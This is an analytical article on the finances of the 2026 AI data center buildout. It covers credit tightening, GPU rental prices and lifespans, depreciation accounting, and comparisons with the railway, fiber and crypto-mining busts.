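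The shortfall can then make itself worse. Chipmakers with falling sales have less money to invest in their customers, who then buy less compute. Some funding also depends directly on the recipient's sales. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so that money might disappear in the year Anthropic needed it. Falling rents also make chips worth less as security for loans, so a demand shortfall is likely to lead to a credit squeeze even if lenders were willing to lend at first.

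Several things would slow the fall. Lower prices may bring in new customers, and chips that still earn enough to cover their running costs would stay in use. The rich cloud companies can cover large losses with profits from their other businesses. Once companies build less, demand can eventually catch up with supply. The effect of lower prices is the least certain of these. If customers left because the AI did not do what they needed, a discount would not bring many of them back.

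### A bust that starts with lenders

Borrowing makes a data center's profits very sensitive to interest rates. Suppose a site earns r on its total cost each year and its owners borrow D dollars at interest rate i for every E dollars of their own. Their return on their own money is

r + (D ÷ E) × (r − i).

A site that earns 12% and borrows 80% of its cost has a D ÷ E of 4. If it borrows at 7%, its owners earn 32% a year on their equity. At 10% they earn 20%, and at 15% they earn nothing, although the tenant pays the same rent in each case. Borrowing costs on some projects were approaching the 12% return that the projects needed, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology site The Information.

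Builders then postpone sites or make them smaller. Those with a weak tenant or little experience stop first, because lenders can earn almost as much on safer projects. Companies that already owe money have to replace old loans with more expensive ones. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, and net interest took up about a quarter of its second-quarter revenue. If it refinanced all of that debt at 15%, interest would take up more than half of the same revenue. The refinancing could only happen gradually, as old loans came due, and CoreWeave's revenue had more than doubled in a year.

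A credit squeeze gets worse mainly because it delays construction. When a neocloud can't borrow enough to finish a site on time, its customer may gain the right to cancel, and losing the contract makes borrowing even harder. Nscale, for example, had about 25,000 of its nearly 500,000 planned advanced chips online in August, and Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for about 85% of its contracts. Developers that need outside money, such as OpenAI, may also have to cut their purchases, leaving their suppliers short of customers.

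But while people still want AI, a squeeze also makes working data centers more valuable. Fewer new sites mean less competition, and rents for chips rose in the autumn of 2026. Tom Murphy of the investment firm Columbia Threadneedle made a similar point about local opposition to new sites, which he said makes those already running more valuable. Higher rents help owners repay their debts, and high yields eventually attract lenders willing to take the risk.

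Neoclouds that cannot survive on their own may sell to a buyer with cash. Gartner predicts that 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, a forecast that includes mergers as well as failures. Shareholders of a neocloud that sells could lose nearly everything while its chips keep running for the new owner.

A squeeze does much less damage than a shortfall if demand stays strong, since a shortage of chips gives someone a reason to fund more of them. A squeeze is dangerous mainly if it lasts until the developers run out of cash.

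### The squeeze of autumn 2026

Borrowing was getting cheaper in the first half of 2026. In June the data center builder Applied Digital funded a site for CoreWeave by selling $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7%, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*).

The strain appeared first among the richest borrowers. In February, investors ordered nearly five dollars of bonds for each dollar that hyperscalers offered, but by July they ordered less than two. Strategists at JPMorgan blamed the growing number of bonds for sale. The extra interest that investors demand on hyperscalers' bonds has risen by about a quarter of a percentage point this year, compared with 0.04 points for safe corporate bonds in general. The increase is a small cost for Amazon, but investors who want no more of its bonds leave other borrowers with fewer buyers.

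Worldwide sales of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. June was unusual because Nvidia and SpaceX had each sold $25 billion of bonds around that time, but even without those two sales, the total would have fallen by nearly two thirds.

Lenders also asked for better terms. From July, all four junk bonds for data centers sold below face value, compared with three of the previous ten. One borrower, a bitcoin miner called CleanSpark that is building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, at 7.875% interest, and promised to repay some of the money early. Three large banks, Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, became choosier about project loans. Then Oracle gave notice that delays in getting power to its New Mexico site might excuse it from its obligations there. People close to the deal said that Oracle would still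 owe rent, but the notice led other lenders to reread their contracts.

The worst days came in mid-October. OpenAI had postponed its share sale and revealed that its revenue was lower than investors had thought, while Anthropic's growth had slowed. On October 14, an unexpectedly high inflation figure briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%. Phillips and Peck (2026) report in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% that day and its bonds fell for a second day, and that it was hard to identify a single cause. The next day, bonds that fund data centers were priced well below face value, even for sites with excellent tenants, according to 赵's *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售*, a Chinese account of a Financial Times report.

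| Borrower or site | Tenant | Price per dollar of face value |
|---|---|---|
| Hut 8's site in Texas | Nvidia | about 92 cents |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | about 92 cents |
| QTS's site in Georgia | Microsoft | below 88 cents |
| Oracle's site in Michigan | Oracle | 87 cents |
| CoreWeave (the whole company) | several | below 80 cents |

The first four prices don't mean investors expected Nvidia or Microsoft to stop paying rent. A 15-year bond that pays 6.5% falls to about 91 cents on the dollar if investors start to demand 7.5%, whatever the reason. Government bond yields had risen, and average junk yields were at an 18-month high of 8.41%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Investors were also charging more for the risk that a builder would finish late. Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer of the insurer Allianz,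 said investors had previously charged too little for this risk.

The price of CoreWeave's debt, however, reflected real doubt about the company. Its bonds due in July 2032 yielded 9.675% when it issued them in June. Anyone who bought them at just under 80 cents on the dollar in October would earn about 15% a year if CoreWeave paid in full. Insurance against a default cost nearly 11% of the insured sum a year. On the usual assumption that lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar, this implies about a 60% chance of default within five years (1 − e^(−0.11 × 5 ÷ 0.6)). Such estimates tend to be too high, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

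The fall in price cost CoreWeave nothing on the bonds it had already sold, but it matters when the company next borrows without security. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the same week that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling. He could be right if its newer loans, secured on chips and on contracts with strong customers, are cheaper than its older ones.

The squeeze had not ended by mid-November. CoreWeave's bond yield passed 16%, a rise that CNBC linked to new political hurdles for data centers, according to Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026). QTS, a data center company owned by the investment firm Blackstone, had hoped to borrow $800 million and settled for about $300 million. Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that some investors thought the interest too low and others had already lent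 QTS as much as they could. Blackstone preferred to borrow less rather than pay a higher rate.

That choice was a sign of strength as well as strain, since a desperate borrower would have paid more. As of early October, no large deal had collapsed for lack of willing lenders. Connor Minnaar, a bond manager at Manulife, said the change amounted to concessions on terms and that many companies cared more about getting capacity running quickly than about the cost of borrowing.

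Anthropic's listing on November 19 was stronger evidence that money was still available. Its shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That implies an offer price of about $83, above the $70–78 the company had proposed two days before. The listing was the largest ever and raised more than Anthropic has to pay for compute over the following year. So share buyers were still eager to fund a developer with fast-growing sales in the same month that lenders were turning away from companies that build for developers. The money should still reach some of those builders as Anthropic pays its bills.

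Lenders were reacting partly to news about revenue, so the squeeze was partly connected to demand. But sales had still grown, just more slowly than investors hoped.

### Why projects stopped

At least 47 large US data center projects ran into serious trouble in 2026, according to the regulatory data firm RegLayer. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, writes that all of them have fallen through. Parekh more carefully describes the same projects as delayed, withdrawn or blocked, and a delayed site may still open. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein think only about 35% of the planned US sites are credible. Many of the others would probably have failed in a boom too, because companies often announce several sites and expect to build only a few.

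Lack of electricity stopped some projects that had money and customers. Microsoft reportedly withdrew as the main customer of Nscale's first British data center, at Loughton in Essex, because the grid was not expected to supply it until the 2030s. Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft is unchanged and it is looking at other sources of power. Utility regulators in parts of the United States are refusing new connections to projects that do not bring their own electricity.

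Local opposition often shows up as trouble getting power. Oracle's New Mexico site had about $18 billion of loans and OpenAI as a tenant, but its power permits were delayed amid protests from residents. People object to the water, noise and air pollution, and more than 1,000 US communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026. New York and Texas put strict limits on new projects. These limits reduce the supply of compute even when demand and credit are plentiful, and they make existing sites more valuable.

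Lack of money mostly caused delays. SB Energy and Firmus, an Australian data center company backed by Nvidia, put their share sales on hold. The neocloud Nebius had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its planned capacity. None of these companies had announced that it was abandoning its plans for lack of funds.

The causes also make one another worse. If a site waits two years for power, its builder pays two more years of interest before the site earns anything. On $1 billion of debt, that adds about $145 million at 7% and about $254 million at 12%. A delay that a builder could survive when credit is easy may end the project when credit is tight.

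### Damage beyond the industry

Citi Research warned in July that a fall in AI investment could cause a mild recession in the United States. Ma reports that AI-related investment had accounted for more than half of the country's real economic growth in recent quarters.

By a rough calculation, if the four largest spenders halved their $730 billion of capital spending within a year, the cut would equal about 1.2% of US output. If half of the lost spending had gone on imports, which do not count toward output, the direct loss would be about 0.6%. That would slow a growing economy but not shrink it.

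The rest would have to come from households. Citi's analysts point out that rising share prices have let Americans spend more than their incomes alone would allow, and that savings are very low. By a common rule of thumb, people spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A $10 trillion fall in share prices would cut spending by $300 billion, or another 1% of output. The two effects together would take away most of a normal year's growth. Foreign suppliers such as Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the loss from lower imports.

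Losses on debt could add to this. The Economist estimated that companies across the AI supply chain, including electricity companies, had borrowed nearly $850 billion so far in 2026 and owed more than $3 trillion in all. Most of that is probably safe, because large profitable companies owe much of it. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, was more concerned about the links between companies. It warned that a considerable share of the industry's financing and business relationships is circular, with customers and suppliers funding each other, so trouble at one company could quickly reach the others.

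Some of the losses would fall on people who never chose to lend to AI companies. For example, an exchange-traded fund from F/m Investments that tracks a bond index holds unsecured CoreWeave bonds.

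## What would surplus chips cost to rent, and how long would they last?

Most of the chips left behind by a bust would still work. Their value would depend on the rent they could earn, what they cost to run and how many years they had left.

### The lowest rent worth accepting

Because the purchase price is a sunk cost, an owner should accept any rent above the running cost. If owners have more chips than customers want to rent, they have a reason to keep undercutting one another until the rent barely covers the running cost.

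Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, is a good example because many people have studied its costs. It draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the economics of inference, assumes that a year's repairs cost 3% of the purchase price. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the price of an H100 in late 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. Zeoli also estimates what an owner pays to rent space in someone else's data center.

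| Cost of running one H100 for an hour | |
|---|---|
| Electricity (1.4 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour) | $0.11 |
| Repairs (3% of $40,000 a year) | $0.14 |
| **Total in the owner's own building** | **$0.25** |
| Rented space | $0.36 |
| **Total in rented space** | **$0.61** |

Staff would add to the cost, though probably little per chip for a company with tens of thousands of them. Other estimates are similar. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of running a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips at about $0.2 million a year, or about 32 cents an hour per chip. Zeoli's own total is about 40 cents, with less for electricity and no separate amount for repairs.

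In mid-October 2026, renters were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to an index of completed rentals in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That rent could fall by more than three quarters before a chip in rented space stopped covering its running cost, and by about 90% before a chip in its owner's building did. The cost of rented space may not matter at first, because a neocloud with a 15-year lease owes it whether or not its chips are on. Until it can get out of the lease, the neocloud should rent out its chips at any price above 25 cents an hour.

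Covering the full cost requires a much higher rent. To recover $40,000 in five years with a 12% return, an H100 in rented space must bring in about $1.88 an hour, even if customers rent it around the clock.

Eight cents a kilowatt-hour is a plausible price for grid power, but some builders who can't get a connection burn gas on site. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that this costs about 21 cents a kilowatt-hour at a site with 24,000 chips and 14 cents at one with 500,000. At those prices, an H100's electricity would cost 20 to 29 cents an hour. Judging by how the estimates change with the gas price, though, fuel accounts for only about 9 of the 21 cents and 6 of the 14. Most of the rest pays for the turbines and the return on them, which are sunk costs too. Once the turbines are in place, an extra hour of computing costs about as much as it would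 on grid power.

### How far rents could fall

Rents might stay well above running cost even in a serious glut. If renters as a group spent a fixed sum on computing power, doubling the supply would halve the rent, and supply would have to grow elevenfold to bring an H100's rent down from $2.74 to 25 cents. If supply doubled while spending halved, the rent would fall to about 69 cents, and almost every H100 would still be worth running. If supply quadrupled while spending halved, the rent would fall to 34 cents, and owners would start to switch off chips as their leases ended. Rents would fall less if cheap computing power attracted enough new users to raise total spending.

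Older chips would become uneconomic first. If a newer chip did five times the work of an H100, cost 50 cents an hour to run and rented for $1 an hour, its owner would still earn 50 cents an hour. To match that price for the same work, an H100 would have to rent for 20 cents an hour, which is less than its electricity and repairs cost, so its owner would save money by switching it off. A halt in construction would help owners of old chips by keeping newer chips off the market.

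Contracts would slow the fall in rental prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that customers rent most AI chips, measured by value, under negotiated contracts of several months to five years. Companies that rent chips out on demand usually keep their price fixed for a long time and change it only when too many chips are idle or none are free. In a glut, chips would therefore sit idle first, and advertised prices would fall later, in jumps.

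Nvidia has also guaranteed some neoclouds a minimum income by promising to rent their chips at agreed prices if other customers don't. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) gives an example in which the guarantee averages $2.36 an hour over six years for a GB300, one of Nvidia's newer chips. A six-year contract for the same chip cost about $4 an hour. At the guaranteed rate, a neocloud could repay its lenders but would earn roughly nothing for its shareholders. If Nvidia had to rent chips it didn't need, it would probably rent them out again for whatever it could get, so the guarantee would not hold up the market price.

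### Two busts, opposite effects

A demand shortfall lowers rents. But a credit squeeze can raise them by delaying new supply, at least until developers also run short of money and rent fewer chips.

Rental prices and contract renewals in 2026 fit a shortage of chips better than a shortage of customers. H100s rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and the hourly price on a one-year contract fell from about $3 later that year to $1.70 by October 2025. It then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, although most people in the market had expected it to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed two- or three-year-old H100 contracts at the original rate.

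The newer B200, a Blackwell chip, cost 28% more to rent by the hour in November than in May, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Its price rose 22% on one-year contracts and 14% on two-year contracts. The smaller rises on longer contracts suggest that renters expected the shortage to ease. Rental prices for H100s and older A100s rose clearly less.

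But H100 rents climbed fastest in the first half of the year, when borrowing was getting cheaper, so a credit squeeze did not start the rise. SemiAnalysis attributes the climb to demand for coding tools, image and video generation, and models that anyone can download and run. Higher memory prices also made servers so expensive that some builders delayed or dropped their plans. By July, Nishball and colleagues thought finance was becoming one of the main limits on new supply, as data centers had been in 2025 and chip production in early 2026. Tight credit may have helped keep rents high in the autumn, but demand was growing at the same time, and nobody has separated the two effects.

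### How far the price indexes disagree

No exchange records the price of every rental, so each index depends on whose prices it collects.

| Measure | Chip | Date in 2026 | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis | H100 | March | $2.35 |
| Completed neocloud rentals | H100 | October 16 | $2.74 |
| Median advertised price | H100 | October 12–18 | $3.53 |
| Implied rental price, EconoTimes | H100 | November 28 | $2.95 |
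| Composite index, SemiAnalysis | B200 | April | $3.68 |
| Implied rental price, EconoTimes | B200 | November 28 | $9.52 |

The median advertised price for an H100 in mid-October was 29% above what renters paid in completed deals. Much of that gap probably comes from discounts for large customers, since the index of completed rentals gives more weight to larger deals.

Indexes can also differ on the direction of prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that gives the most weight to hyperscalers. That index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 for an H100 from October 2025 to March 2026, while the price of one-year contracts rose by 38%. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, so the index had little to record and did not show the shortage.

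Timing alone can't explain the gap between the two B200 prices. Raising the April figure by the 28% that Silicon Data found would give about $4.70, half of what EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports for late November. The same article lists an H200 at $6.88, more than twice the price of an H100, although the two chips differ mainly in their memory. The EconoTimes prices are useful for comparing one week with the next, but using them to calculate an owner's income could be a serious mistake.

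There were also signs of weakness in late November. The rent for a B300, a Blackwell chip with more memory than the B200, fell 5.7% in a week. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus that cast doubt on the belief that demand was unlimited. Total spending on AI models grew only 8% in November, after 40% in October, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Customers used 79% more tokens, but the average price per token fell 39%.

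One cause of the surplus was a new US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s after the rule. Losing Chinese renters affects the chips' owners in the same way as a fall in demand, though those renters still want the computing power. If other customers take the chips within a few months, the shortage is probably not over. A fall in the price of one-year contracts across several kinds of chip would be stronger evidence of a glut.

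### How soon chips break

The most pessimistic estimates of how long AI chips last are one to three years under heavy use, but Zeoli traces them to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet engineer. The computer scientist David Bader gave another common figure, that 9% of AI chips fail each year, in Duffy's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, a CNN article from December 2025.

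Zeoli traces the 9% to Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from their memory, or about 9 a year for every 100 chips. But operators could often fix these faults by restarting the chip. At Delta, a computer system at the University of Illinois, operators replaced four of 448 A100s in about two and a half years and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s a year.

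Those rates are uncertain. Only two H100s were replaced, so the true rate for H100s could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%. Delta's H100s were also busy only about 20% of the time in their first months (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*), while commercial owners try to keep their chips busy day and night.

Zeoli also mentions a much larger system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which used 27,756 older V100 chips heavily for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them had a serious memory error. But Cui and colleagues found that memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the chip, so counting memory errors misses most failures.

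Even the pessimistic failure rate of 9% a year would leave 57% of chips working after six years. Cloud companies have kept older models for longer than that. Google retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after they came out, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. Those chips used less than half as much power as an H100, so newer ones may not last as long, but the available evidence doesn't suggest that most will fail within three years.

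Faults matter more to companies that use many chips at once. Each of Delta's servers was available 99.5% of the time, or all but about seven minutes a day. But when Cui and colleagues simulated larger systems, they found that an operator would need 5–20% more chips than a job required, to cover for those under repair. An owner could therefore use aging chips for inference, where another server can take over a user's request, long after their faults had begun to disrupt big training runs.

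### How newer chips reduce the rent

An old chip loses most of its value because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and space. The A100 has the longest price history of the chips still in wide use. Amazon began renting it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a decline of about 18% a year. Zeoli estimates it still earns about three times its running cost, and CoreWeave signed a contract in August to rent out A100s until 2029.

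If A100 rents kept falling at 18% a year, they would reach 40 cents in about six years, when the chip would be twelve years old. If they fell twice as fast, it would take under three years. In both cases the chip would last longer than the critics expect, though its owner would earn very little toward the end.

The critics have a stronger case about the whole data center. The investor Paul Kedrosky argues that, unlike the fiber-optic cable left over from the dot-com boom, an AI data center stops being useful unless someone keeps buying new chips for it. Experts told Duffy that companies could use a chip to train large models for 18 months to three years, then give it lighter work for several more years. Bader estimated that the lighter work could last about five years.

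Rental evidence supports the second stage better than the first. SemiAnalysis found that H100s could still offer the best value for training in early 2026, well over three years after their release. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in late 2025 that chips shipped six years earlier were running at full capacity. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but A100 rents support her claim.

All this evidence comes from a boom, in which people who could not get new chips rented old ones, so nobody has seen what an H100 would earn in a glut. The closest test was the 2025 decline, when the price of a one-year H100 contract fell to $1.70 an hour. That was still nearly three times the cost of running one in rented space.

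When a chip was bought may matter more than how long it lasts. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 earned about $65,000 above running costs in three years, but this assumes the owner always rented it at hourly prices. If the owner had instead signed a new one-year contract each autumn, at the middle of SemiAnalysis' price ranges and with Zeoli's running cost, the chip would have earned about $50,000, just enough to recover $40,000 with a 12% return. Early owners could therefore survive a collapse in rents, but someone who bought a B200 in autumn 2026 would lose most of their investment.

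### What companies put in their accounts

Companies depreciate their chips over the time they expect them to last. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects these estimates from the companies' latest annual reports. The estimates cover servers in general because none of the companies lists AI chips separately.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Last change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, 5 for some | Cut some from 6 to 5 years in 2025 |
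| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 years in 2025 |
| Alphabet | generally 6 years | None in the latest report |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None in the latest report |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 years in 2023 |

On the same day, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers last and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of progress in AI, and its change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation. Meta's change cut its depreciation by $2.9 billion.

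The investor Michael Burry thinks such estimates are far too long. In late 2025 he accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) doubts the accusation, because two companies may reasonably plan to keep the same server for different periods, and a company that overestimates a server's life has to record the loss later. Amazon, for example, took charges of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early. This answers the accusation of fraud fairly well, but it doesn't show that the estimates would hold in a glut, because the companies based them on boom conditions.

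In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) answers the companies' defenders by noting that a chip still working after six years shows such a life is possible, but its owner may still have paid too much for it. Rajgopal separates a chip's value in the accounts from what it earns for its owner, what a buyer would pay for it and what the same computing power would cost new. In a glut, the last two could fall sharply while the value in the accounts barely changed.

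US accounting rules make that delay likely. A company first compares the book value of a group of assets with the total cash it expects from them, without discounting later cash. Suppose a chip has a book value of $20,000 and will earn $7,000 a year above running costs for three more years. The total of $21,000 exceeds the book value, so the company does not write the chip down, even though it is worth only about $16,800 to an investor who wants a 12% return.

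Slower growth would also make a company's accounts look worse, even if its chips did not change. Nearly all companies charge the same depreciation on a chip every year, but chips earn most of their money early. In a fast-growing company most chips are young, so depreciation looks small compared with income. Zeoli estimates that depreciation takes up 29% of the chips' net cash if the stock of chips grows 75% a year, but 40% if it stops growing. A company that stopped expanding would therefore see its profit margin on chips fall by about ten percentage points, which could alarm already nervous investors.

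### Other uses for the chips and sites

Scientists are the obvious users of surplus chips outside AI. Researchers use the Delta system's 1,168 chips for many kinds of science as well as for AI, and its A100s were busy about half the time. But this market is small compared with the possible surplus. If the four largest spenders put 60% of their 2026 budgets into chips at about $42,000 each, they would buy about ten million chips. A hundred systems the size of Delta would use just over 1% of those. Many simulations also need high-precision arithmetic, which chipmakers have improved much less in recent AI chips than the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

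Most surplus chips would therefore keep running AI, but at lower prices. Meta could use them to choose which posts and advertisements to show users, and developers could run more experiments or give users longer answers.

The buildings would keep their value better than the chips, but they account for a smaller share of the spending. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of a rack of 72 chips at $4.5 million, including everything around it.

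| Part of the cost | Per rack |
|---|---|
| Server rack with chips | $3.00 million |
| Electrical systems | $0.53 million |
| Cooling | $0.38 million |
| Building | $0.24 million |
| Land | $0.12 million |
| Other | $0.24 million |

Someone who took over a site for free and replaced all its chips would save at most a third of the cost of building a new site. So Kedrosky is right that about two thirds of the investment needs regular replacement. Even the remaining third may need work, because newer chips can require different power supplies and cooling.

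A power connection may be the most valuable part of a site while electricity is short. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 earns almost $2 for each kilowatt-hour it uses, so a builder can afford to pay 21 cents per kilowatt-hour for gas power to avoid waiting for the grid. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the United States will be 32 gigawatts short of the power its data centers need through 2028. That shortage would remain in a credit squeeze but shrink if demand for computing fell short. At a rent of 34 cents an hour, an H100 would earn only 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a factory might be willing to pay more for the connection than a data center could.

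### Chips waiting for power

Some chips are not connected. In August 2026 Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks before their sites were ready, and about $3 billion more each month, according to emails that Business Insider reported and Sterling describes. Amazon said keeping equipment near its sites is normal practice, and it has not disclosed how many racks are waiting or for how long.

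A chip wears little in storage, but it misses the months when it could earn the most. If its yearly income above running costs falls by 18% a year, as A100 rents have, and newer chips push it out of the market after six years, spending its first year in storage forfeits about a quarter of what it could have earned. Storage also ties up capital, and if that capital costs 12% a year, $5 billion of idle racks costs Amazon $50 million a month.

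A stored chip can be moved, unlike a half-finished building. In a credit squeeze, a builder who runs out of money could sell its chips to a company that has power but too few chips, and might get a good price. In a demand shortfall, there would be fewer buyers and the price might fall every month, so owners would have to either sell at a loss or pay for storage and hope for a recovery. Some chips would also go to buyers whom governments want to keep out. One seller in Shenzhen who was offering B300s in November said he also sells to Russians and Iranians.

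## What did earlier investment busts leave behind?

Investors have paid for too much new technology before, and other people have often kept using it after the investors lost their money. How much use they got depended on how soon demand caught up and whether the equipment could last that long.

| | British railways, 1840s | US long-distance fiber, around 2000 | Graphics chips for mining, 2018 and 2022 | Chinese AI data centers, 2024–25 |
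|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | About £160 million in six years | About $100 billion | Perhaps $15 billion before the 2022 crash | Over 430 billion yuan planned for 128 projects |
| Fall in price | Shares fell 64% | Surviving companies' shares fell 90% or more | Used chips lost about half their price | Rent for H100s fell 58% |
| Who took over | Larger railway companies | Rival carriers, investors and later Google | Gamers and small cloud companies | Few reported sales |
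| Time until full use | In use at once, busy after ten years or more | Many years | Months for gaming chips | A year or two for the best, others still idle in late 2026 |
| Working life | A century or more | Decades | Several years | About six years for the chips |

The price falls are only roughly comparable, because they cover shares, chips and rents.

### British railways

In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimates that investment in the British railway boom of the 1840s peaked in 1847 at £44 million, or 7.3% of British output. Relative to the economy, that is about three times what the four largest AI spenders plan to spend in 2026.

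Promoters told railway investors that a mile of line would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year. But new lines tended to cost 50–100% more and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500, according to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012). Investors had expected a return of 10% before running costs but got 2.5–5%, when safe government bonds paid about 3%. Railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

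Railway construction continued for years after the shares began to fall. Even in 1850, companies spent more on building railways than in any year before 1845. Shareholders had lost their enthusiasm, but they had put so much money into half-built lines that a small return seemed better than none. Owners of half-built data centers would face a similar choice but have less reason to continue. A railway company had to buy land and dig cuttings before it could run a train, while the owner of an empty data center has yet to buy the chips, which make up about two thirds of the cost.

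Odlyzko told Transformer that hardly any of the finished lines stood unused and that their revenue covered their running costs. They took much longer to become busy. Odlyzko's 2010 figures show annual revenue per mile falling from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and not passing its 1845 level until 1856. The 2012 paper gives a much higher figure for 1845, £3,470, which would mean the recovery took even longer.

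Stronger railway companies usually absorbed weak ones. The East Anglian Railway, for example, spent more than twice as much per mile as its promoters had planned, and its 1855 revenue, before operating expenses such as coal and staff, was only 3.7% of its construction cost. It became part of the Great Eastern Railway in 1862.

Britain's railway enthusiasts in the 1840s were right about the technology. They expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, but it took until the early 1920s to reach about 24,000 miles. They also expected revenue to grow tenfold, from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by 1850 or 1852, but it was £15 million in 1852. Revenue had grown tenfold before, after a smaller railway boom in the 1830s. But by 1845 railways already took in more than 1% of national output, so another tenfold rise would have required customers to spend over 10% of national output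 on trains. AI developers have also grown quickly from a small base, so their past growth is a poor guide to what they can sell once they are large.

Railway shares also collapsed after the boom of the 1830s, but the lines succeeded a few years later and investors who had held on did well. Share prices can therefore fall before demand arrives, so a crash is weak evidence that nobody will need the assets. Unfortunately, investors in the 1840s also learned from the success of those lines to ignore the sceptics.

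The historian William Quinn, quoted in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), says that Britain's railway boom of the 1840s left the country with a badly planned network that still causes problems, while much of Europe planned its lines centrally. Quinn also finds that a bust does less damage when banks stay out of the boom. Individuals provided most of the money for British railways, whereas AI companies have borrowed much more, so the mild aftermath of the 1840s is not a safe guide to what would follow an AI bust.

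### Fiber for the internet

In the late 1990s, nearly everyone in the telecom industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than tenfold growth a year. Executives at WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET carried much of the traffic, repeated the claim for years. Odlyzko found at the time that traffic was only doubling each year. After three years, a company that had built for tenfold annual growth would have 125 times the capacity it needed if traffic had doubled each year.

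Building the new long-distance networks in the United States cost about $100 billion. While they were being built, equipment makers were learning to send many colors of light down a single fiber, each carrying its own data, so one fiber could soon carry as much as dozens had before. This added to the glut of network capacity without any new cable, much as more efficient software could leave AI chips idle.

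Global Crossing, which had built a network on land and under the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $22.4 billion of listed assets. ST Telemedia of Singapore then bought 61.5% of the reorganized company for $250 million. That price valued the whole company at about $400 million, less than 2% of its listed assets. WorldCom failed in July 2002, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history.

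By a widely quoted estimate, less than 3% of US long-distance fiber was carrying traffic at that time. The rest, known as dark fiber, stayed in the ground for years at almost no cost. Companies that later wanted to use it needed new equipment only at its two ends. Google was buying dark fiber by 2005, and cheap capacity helped make online video affordable. Level 3, a carrier that had survived the crash, bought several rivals' networks and took over Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt.

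The cable was also a small part of the builders' spending. Much of a network's cost is digging and laying ducts, which last for decades and can take new fiber when the old wears out. In an AI data center, by contrast, the chips age fastest and are also the most expensive part.

### Chips that mined cryptocurrency

The closest precedent for surplus AI hardware involves the same kind of chip, the graphics chip. Until 2022, people could mine a cryptocurrency called ether by using these chips to solve puzzles that secured the Ethereum network. When ether was expensive, miners bought so many chips that gamers struggled to find any.

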